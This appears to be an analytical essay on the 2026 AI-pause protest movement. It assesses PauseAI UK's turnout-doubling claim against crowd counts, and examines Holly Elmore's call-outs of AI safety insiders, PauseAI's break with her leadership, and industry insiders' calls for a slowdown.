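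The two demands fit together quite well. At the February march, PauseAI asked company heads to back a pause publicly and called this the first step towards binding international regulation. Stop AI would presumably find both the promise and the treaty inadequate, because either would let development resume one day.

### Does turnout double every seven months?

If protests are meant to show politicians how many people care, their size matters. PauseAI UK wrote in 2026 that attendance at its protests had been doubling about every seven months. In one of its scenarios for success, attendance keeps doubling until an AI disaster alarms the country, and a million people then march on Westminster.

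A sympathetic critic found a less regular pattern in the figures behind the claim. About 20 people came in November 2023 and about the same number in May 2024. Turnout was surprisingly low in February 2025, then reached perhaps 75 that June. In February 2026, 300 people marched, about half of them brought by Pull the Plug. The critic calculated that even if the doubling continued, protests would draw only about 10,000 people by early 2029, so the million would depend almost entirely on the disaster.

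Miller accepted most of this. He said he had meant the seven months to show that the protests were growing at an increasing rate, not as an exact number. He thought 150 was too low for PauseAI's share in February, because many people had come for both groups. He said turnout was poor in early 2025 because he had been busy and had put less work into organising, and that attendance always depends heavily on that work. This is believable, but it counts against the trend. PauseAI UK expects progress in AI to be the main driver of its growth, but organisers will still have to book venues and answer volunteers' emails however good the models become.

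The rally of 21 November 2026 is a rough test of whether turnout doubles every seven months. At that rate, turnout would have grown from 300 in February to about 710, or from 150 to about 360. The reported 1,000 is higher than both, and would mean that turnout had doubled about every five months from the higher starting point or every three from the lower.

The figure of 1,000 is shaky, however. Mills gives it in the same sentence as PauseAI's description of the rally as its largest so far, so it may well have come from PauseAI. The next day, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı published a fuller account, *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, which put the crowd only in the "hundreds", the same word the agency used for the February march. The account confirms the organiser and the route, and reports that speakers urged the government to regulate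 AI more strictly. Some placards, translated back from Turkish, read "The stupidest way to die" and "It's still not too late to regulate".

"Hundreds" could mean 400 or 900. If the true number was 500, turnout grew more slowly than predicted if it started at 300, but faster than predicted if it started at 150. A crowd of 500 would also undermine the impression that PauseAI's rally was larger than the broader march two weeks later, which also drew hundreds. The November crowd was probably bigger than PauseAI's own contingent in February, but the counts are too imprecise to establish a doubling time.

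Even an exact count of 1,000 would not show steady growth, because the hacking stories and extinction warnings of September came in between. Miller told Foot that the group had grown along "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI" since its two-person protest in 2023, but then described a sudden jump, saying that everything had "completely changed" in a week. Da Rui and Fournes had expected something like it. They cite Mark and Paul Engler, who write about protest movements and call such a surge a "moment of the whirlwind", when far more people join than a movement could normally attract.

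Most of September's recruits did not march. Tens of thousands had signed up, so even 1,000 marchers would be at most about one in twenty of them. Research that da Rui and Fournes cite suggests why. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. Those who went believed in the cause about as strongly as those who withdrew, but they were more likely to know other participants and to have organised before. Marching to Downing Street is much safer than joining Freedom Summer was, but somebody who joined PauseAI online after a frightening news story may still not know anybody to go with.

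Turnout elsewhere was also uneven. PauseAI demonstrated in Berlin that September, after the heads of large AI companies had warned about superintelligence. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) described this as one of the first rallies of its kind in Germany, under a headline about why so few people protested over AI. Stop the AI Race had drawn a crowd in the "low hundreds" in July, by Sloan's estimate. On 17 September, at the height of the surge in Britain, it held another rally in San Francisco, outside the Dreamforce technology conference. About two dozen people came, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, though it was a Thursday morning, when most people are at work.

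## Holly Elmore's criticism of AI safety insiders

Some of Elmore's harshest criticism is of people who share her fear of extinction. Most of them are insiders, AI safety people who work at AI companies or stay on good terms with them to gain influence. She thinks they give the companies skilled staff and a good reputation, and she says so in call-outs, where she publicly criticizes people by name for their part in AI development. In September 2026 PauseAI publicly disowned her leadership over these call-outs.

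### How her view changed

In 2023 Elmore wanted insiders who worked with companies and outsiders who put public pressure on them to support each other, as she had seen them do in animal advocacy. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, could praise the meat producer Tyson Foods for investing in a start-up while another charity, the Humane League, campaigned against Tyson. She expected public pressure to help AI safety insiders in the same way. ARC, a nonprofit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, had to worry that companies would cut off its access. She suggested that if voters were angry enough, the companies might beg ARC for an evaluation.

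Elmore already worried that people who relied on AI companies for pay or access would come to think like them, and by 2025 she believed this had happened. That June, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (2022), her running thread of short posts, she wrote that effective altruism had "a serious courage problem" and that many of its members cared more about belonging to a tech elite than about what happened to the world.

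When Elmore announced that she was leaving the effective altruism movement's main online forum, she called herself a hypocrite for trying to change the movement from within while telling people they were deluded to think they could change AI companies that way. She said she would no longer go to parties where she had to be nice to people from AI companies, though they could still contact her if they wanted help leaving. The forum's moderators had also reprimanded her for how she expressed her anger, but she broke with the movement over its ties to the companies. She has since returned to the forum to raise money.

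### Why she thinks influence from within fails

Elmore explained her position at length in mid-2026 on *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a podcast episode hosted by Liron Shapira, a member of PauseAI US. She points out that nearly all technical safety researchers either work for AI companies or need their permission to study the models. The companies also offer the most admired jobs in the field, and many researchers have friends who already hold them. She argues that nobody has to bribe these researchers, and compares them to a bank regulator who has an office in the bank, makes all his friends there and comes to think of himself as one of the staff.

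Such people then need a reason to stay, and the one Elmore hears most is that somebody worse would build the technology if Anthropic didn't. She calls this "the Anthropic defense" and objects that people can imagine whatever alternative suits them. A firm promise might protect them from this kind of reasoning. Anthropic made one in its responsible scaling policy, which set out what it would do if its models became more dangerous. Elmore says the company has since abandoned two versions of the policy, yet Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who helped write the first, still works there.

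Elmore doesn't think moderation is a safe middle course. She argues that people who split their effort between a pause and steering Anthropic feel responsible but neglect the urgent task. She calls giving insiders the benefit of the doubt "toxic charity", because the companies can carry on while everyone waits for proof of bad intentions. She also thinks that stopping takes practice, and that people who always find the next step safe enough won't stop before a dangerous one.

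She saw an example when the American government restricted Anthropic's newly released model Fable. She expected people in AI safety to celebrate, but many complained that the government had treated Anthropic unfairly or misunderstood the technical details. Shapira offered a more innocent explanation. He thought Fable would help computer security more than harm it, so someone could oppose that restriction and still want to stop superintelligence.

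Her account of the incentives is believable, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, supported it from experience. Replying to her June 2025 post, he wrote that he had struggled with courage while he worked there, and that money, status and peer pressure affect even people who think they are immune.

But people with bad incentives can still be right. Another reader, Denkenberger, guessed that most effective altruists opposed a pause at that point because they thought it would increase the risk, and that they also disliked the companies' behaviour. He cited the researcher Carl Shulman, who had argued that a pause would do more good later. Elmore answered that Shulman had told her he objected only to unilateral pauses. Denkenberger then quoted Shulman's original remarks, which were more favourable to a binding agreement between great powers but still ranked an early pause below other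 measures. A person could hold Shulman's view about timing without any tie to a company, and Elmore's theory offers no good way to tell such a person from someone the industry has captured.

### The call-outs

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. In a long post, he wrote that companies like Anthropic were building a technology with a significant chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and he went through the reasons against taking the job. Elmore publicly responded "Sellout" and called the post "grade A cope".

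She later told Shapira that she was angriest at seeing people congratulate Carlsmith on his honesty. She is right that listing the objections to a decision doesn't answer them. But she also claimed to know that he chose Anthropic because it was the most exciting place he could work. His post is at least as consistent with him weighing the arguments and narrowly deciding to take the job.

Elmore's criticism of Amanda Askell also mixes insult and argument. Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, leads work on the character of its model Claude and on the "constitution" that describes how Claude should behave. Elmore called her one of the most "egocentric and hubristic people ever". The serious objection behind the insult is that a few employees of one company have no right to choose the values of a system that might one day hold great power over everyone. Shapira replied that Askell works with a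 team and can take in other people's views. His own complaint was that Anthropic encourages people to judge the safety of future AI by the pleasant personality of today's AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter about AI, does not work for an AI company, and puts the chance of catastrophe at about 70 per cent. Elmore complained that he gushes about Claude and goes easy on Anthropic, teaching readers that they can expect AI to kill them and still enjoy it as a hobby. Mowshowitz objected publicly. As Shapira remembered it, Mowshowitz thought the amount of criticism was out of proportion to his role. Elmore said she had written three tweets and was surprised that he took them so personally.

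Shapira then asked why she had spared him, even though he praises Anthropic's programming tool on his show and invests in AI stocks. She said that investing was "playing with fire" but that he did not promote each new model. She also conceded that their friendship might have influenced her, though she accuses others of going easy on their friends.

Shapira's main advice was to separate moral criticism from guesses about people's motives. He thinks Elmore does a service when she tells people that taking a job at an AI company is wrong. He objected when she claimed, without evidence, that the policy analyst Dean Ball had joined OpenAI only because he could not get into Anthropic. Elmore replied that she was willing to speculate more than debaters are supposed to. She said that when she politely asks insiders whether they have considered the danger, they tell her they have been thinking about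 it for ten years. She hopes that an insult will make them examine themselves, and that good people will care more about the consequences of their work than about her rudeness.

Elmore returned to the subject in a daily series of essays in June 2026. In the second of two on call-outs, she wrote that everyone she had called out had made "a conscious deal with the devil". This is hard to reconcile with her description of the bank regulator, who has slowly stopped noticing whose side he is on. The difference matters because people usually judge someone who knowingly does wrong more harshly than someone who has fooled himself, and a public insult may only work on someone who knows he is doing wrong. Someone who has fooled himself can easily dismiss it as a mistake about his motives.

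### Do effective altruists oppose a pause?

Elmore often addresses effective altruists as if they all wanted to work at AI companies, but only 5 per cent of the movement's forum users in one survey wanted to speed up AI development, in a safe American laboratory. Thirteen per cent wanted nobody ever to build human-level AI, 26 per cent wanted some kind of pause now, and 21 per cent would want one after a particular event or threshold. Thirty-one per cent preferred other regulation.

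Denkenberger's guess looks about right on these figures, since only 39 per cent wanted an immediate pause or permanent ban. Hardly anyone shared the companies' apparent wish to go faster. Forum users had also ranked PauseAI US highly in a vote on where to send donations, though not quite highly enough to win any money.

One reader defended Elmore by saying she was mainly criticising people who think AI companies may well kill everyone but stay friendly with them anyway. The survey didn't ask about friends or employers, so its results can't confirm or refute this. Elmore has also said that younger and less involved forum users support a pause about as much as the public does, and that her quarrel is with an influential core in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington. This narrower claim could be true, but it doesn't describe most of the people she addresses when she tells a whole forum that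 it should be ashamed.

Elmore also blames the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). She says it gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and she now believes it wanted Anthropic to win. The funder's former head, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so the suspicion is reasonable. But funders turn down most ideas, and one forum user pointed out that a refusal may only mean an organisation fell just short of the funder's standard.

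### Recruits and lost allies

Elmore believes call-outs bring in members and donations. One forum user agreed that her tone attracts people who still care about AI risk but are tired of the movement's manners and its reluctance to criticise important organisations. Shapira thinks she also makes it easier for others to say that working at an AI company is wrong. He says he can go further in his own criticism because she has gone further than he has.

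Elmore has also put off some sympathisers. A donor who had given $30,000, partly because of her earlier essays, told her it was a mistake to write off people like him. When another sympathiser questioned whether antagonism would win support, she accused him of threatening not to care about the problem. A third person then pointed out that he had worked with one of her own staff on a project arguing for grassroots lobbying of Congress. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account of a PauseAI conference, describes being pleasantly surprised that the strategy was more sensible than online arguments had suggested. People who never attend a conference are left with the impression they get online.

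Nobody has measured whether Elmore's criticism has attracted more people than it has driven away. The comparison with animal advocacy is also inconclusive. One commenter thought harsh moral condemnation had not worked well there. Another cited research on the "radical flank effect", in which extreme campaigners make moderate ones more acceptable, but said they had a low opinion of the field. The effect was also less likely here because both groups had the same name.

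### PauseAI cuts its ties

The shared name became a problem in mid-2026, when da Rui and Fournes published their funding appeal and described PauseAI US in one line as "a distinct entity". Dave Kasten, who works in AI safety, commented to ask for a fuller account of the two groups' early work together. He objected that nobody could judge PauseAI Global without looking at what the American group had done. In a reply that Kasten thought sounded like customer service, a PauseAI staff member said that the appeal was already long, that discussing PauseAI US would blur the distinction between the groups, and that the group would say more later.

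He had reason to press the point, because a visitor to PauseAI's website early in 2026 would have taken Elmore for a colleague. The site still listed her among the leaders of its national chapters and gave PauseAI US as an example of the national organisations whose work it coordinated.

Fournes gave a much clearer answer around the start of September, in an email that a volunteer posted for discussion as *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. He wrote that PauseAI no longer endorsed the current leadership of PauseAI US. PauseAI would criticise harmful actions but not attack anyone's character, which he considered incompatible with its commitment to non-violence. He did not think the movement could win by vilifying people it was trying to bring into discussions, and he wanted to make it easy for people to change their minds.

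Kasten joined the discussion to say that Elmore had repeatedly harassed and psychologised him, and had compared him to a defender of slavery. The argument began with a tweet that she took as support for AI companies and that he said was a joke. One commenter read it the same way she did, but the slavery comparison was far out of proportion to the tweet, and Kasten is the sort of person PauseAI would want on its side. A supporter of the British group wrote that they had hesitated to join because Elmore's approach seemed to be PauseAI's as well.

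Eliezer Yudkowsky said that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the name to do it. He did not endorse all of Fournes's reasons. Several people who disliked Elmore's conduct also thought the new rule was a mistake. They argued that calling an insult a kind of violence makes no sense, and that people need to discuss character when they decide whom to trust with a dangerous technology. One of them proposed instead that organisations comment only on conduct that anyone can check, such as a broken promise, and leave judgements of character to individuals. PauseAI UK had done roughly this in its campaign over Google DeepMind's safety testing. It would be harder for PauseAI US, because Elmore is both its founder and its best-known voice.

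The sharpest argument in the thread was about *Holly's basilisk*, an essay in which Elmore asked AI developers to imagine facing something like the Nuremberg trials after a disaster. She told Shapira that she was not calling for executions or vigilante justice, and that prosecutors might drop prison sentences in exchange for help with safety. But she thought prison would be just for people who knowingly put everyone at risk.

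Her defenders in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* said that fair trials are how societies avoid violence. Critics replied that the Nuremberg court had punished people under laws written after the event, and that opponents who expect prison have no reason to give way. The second objection matters more for a campaign that wants insiders to resign. Safety researchers at AI companies can also give campaigners evidence to show politicians, and they are less likely to help a group whose leader talks about putting them on trial.

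### Insiders ask for a slowdown

In 2026, insiders asked for a slowdown, which suggests they are less captured than Elmore believes. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

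One of September's extinction warnings came from Hubinger, whom Elmore had criticised for staying at Anthropic. Campaigners took his warning to Downing Street, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). His job gave the warning more weight than it would have had from a campaigner. In 2023, Elmore had hoped that insiders and protesters would help each other in this way.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk supported him. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws that would let the government block risky training, but he still opposed a general pause.

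Elmore had offered an explanation for such statements before any of these appeared. She told Shapira that Anthropic's employees need to believe in the company's mission, and that when they begin to doubt it, management relieves the tension by, for example, talking about the option of a pause. This could explain Amodei's essays, but it fits the July statement less well because that came from employees themselves, although signing it did not require them to stop work or leave their jobs.

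Outside pressure is another possible cause. *Politicians to Humanity* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Amodei's first essay came days after a former Anthropic employee said publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the company faced an intense backlash. That employee had left and spoken up, as Elmore tells insiders to do. But Hubinger's warning also reached street protests, even though he had not left.

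The insiders may have become more frightened as the models improved, or years of patient argument inside the companies may have started to work. Commercial motives are possible too, because a company near the front loses less from a slowdown that also binds its rivals. All of these could be true at once, and Elmore's theory is compatible with almost any of them. She can call insiders captured if they stay silent and say they are soothing their consciences or their staff if they speak up. The theory would face a harder test if a leading company accepted a binding limit and lost its lead as a result.
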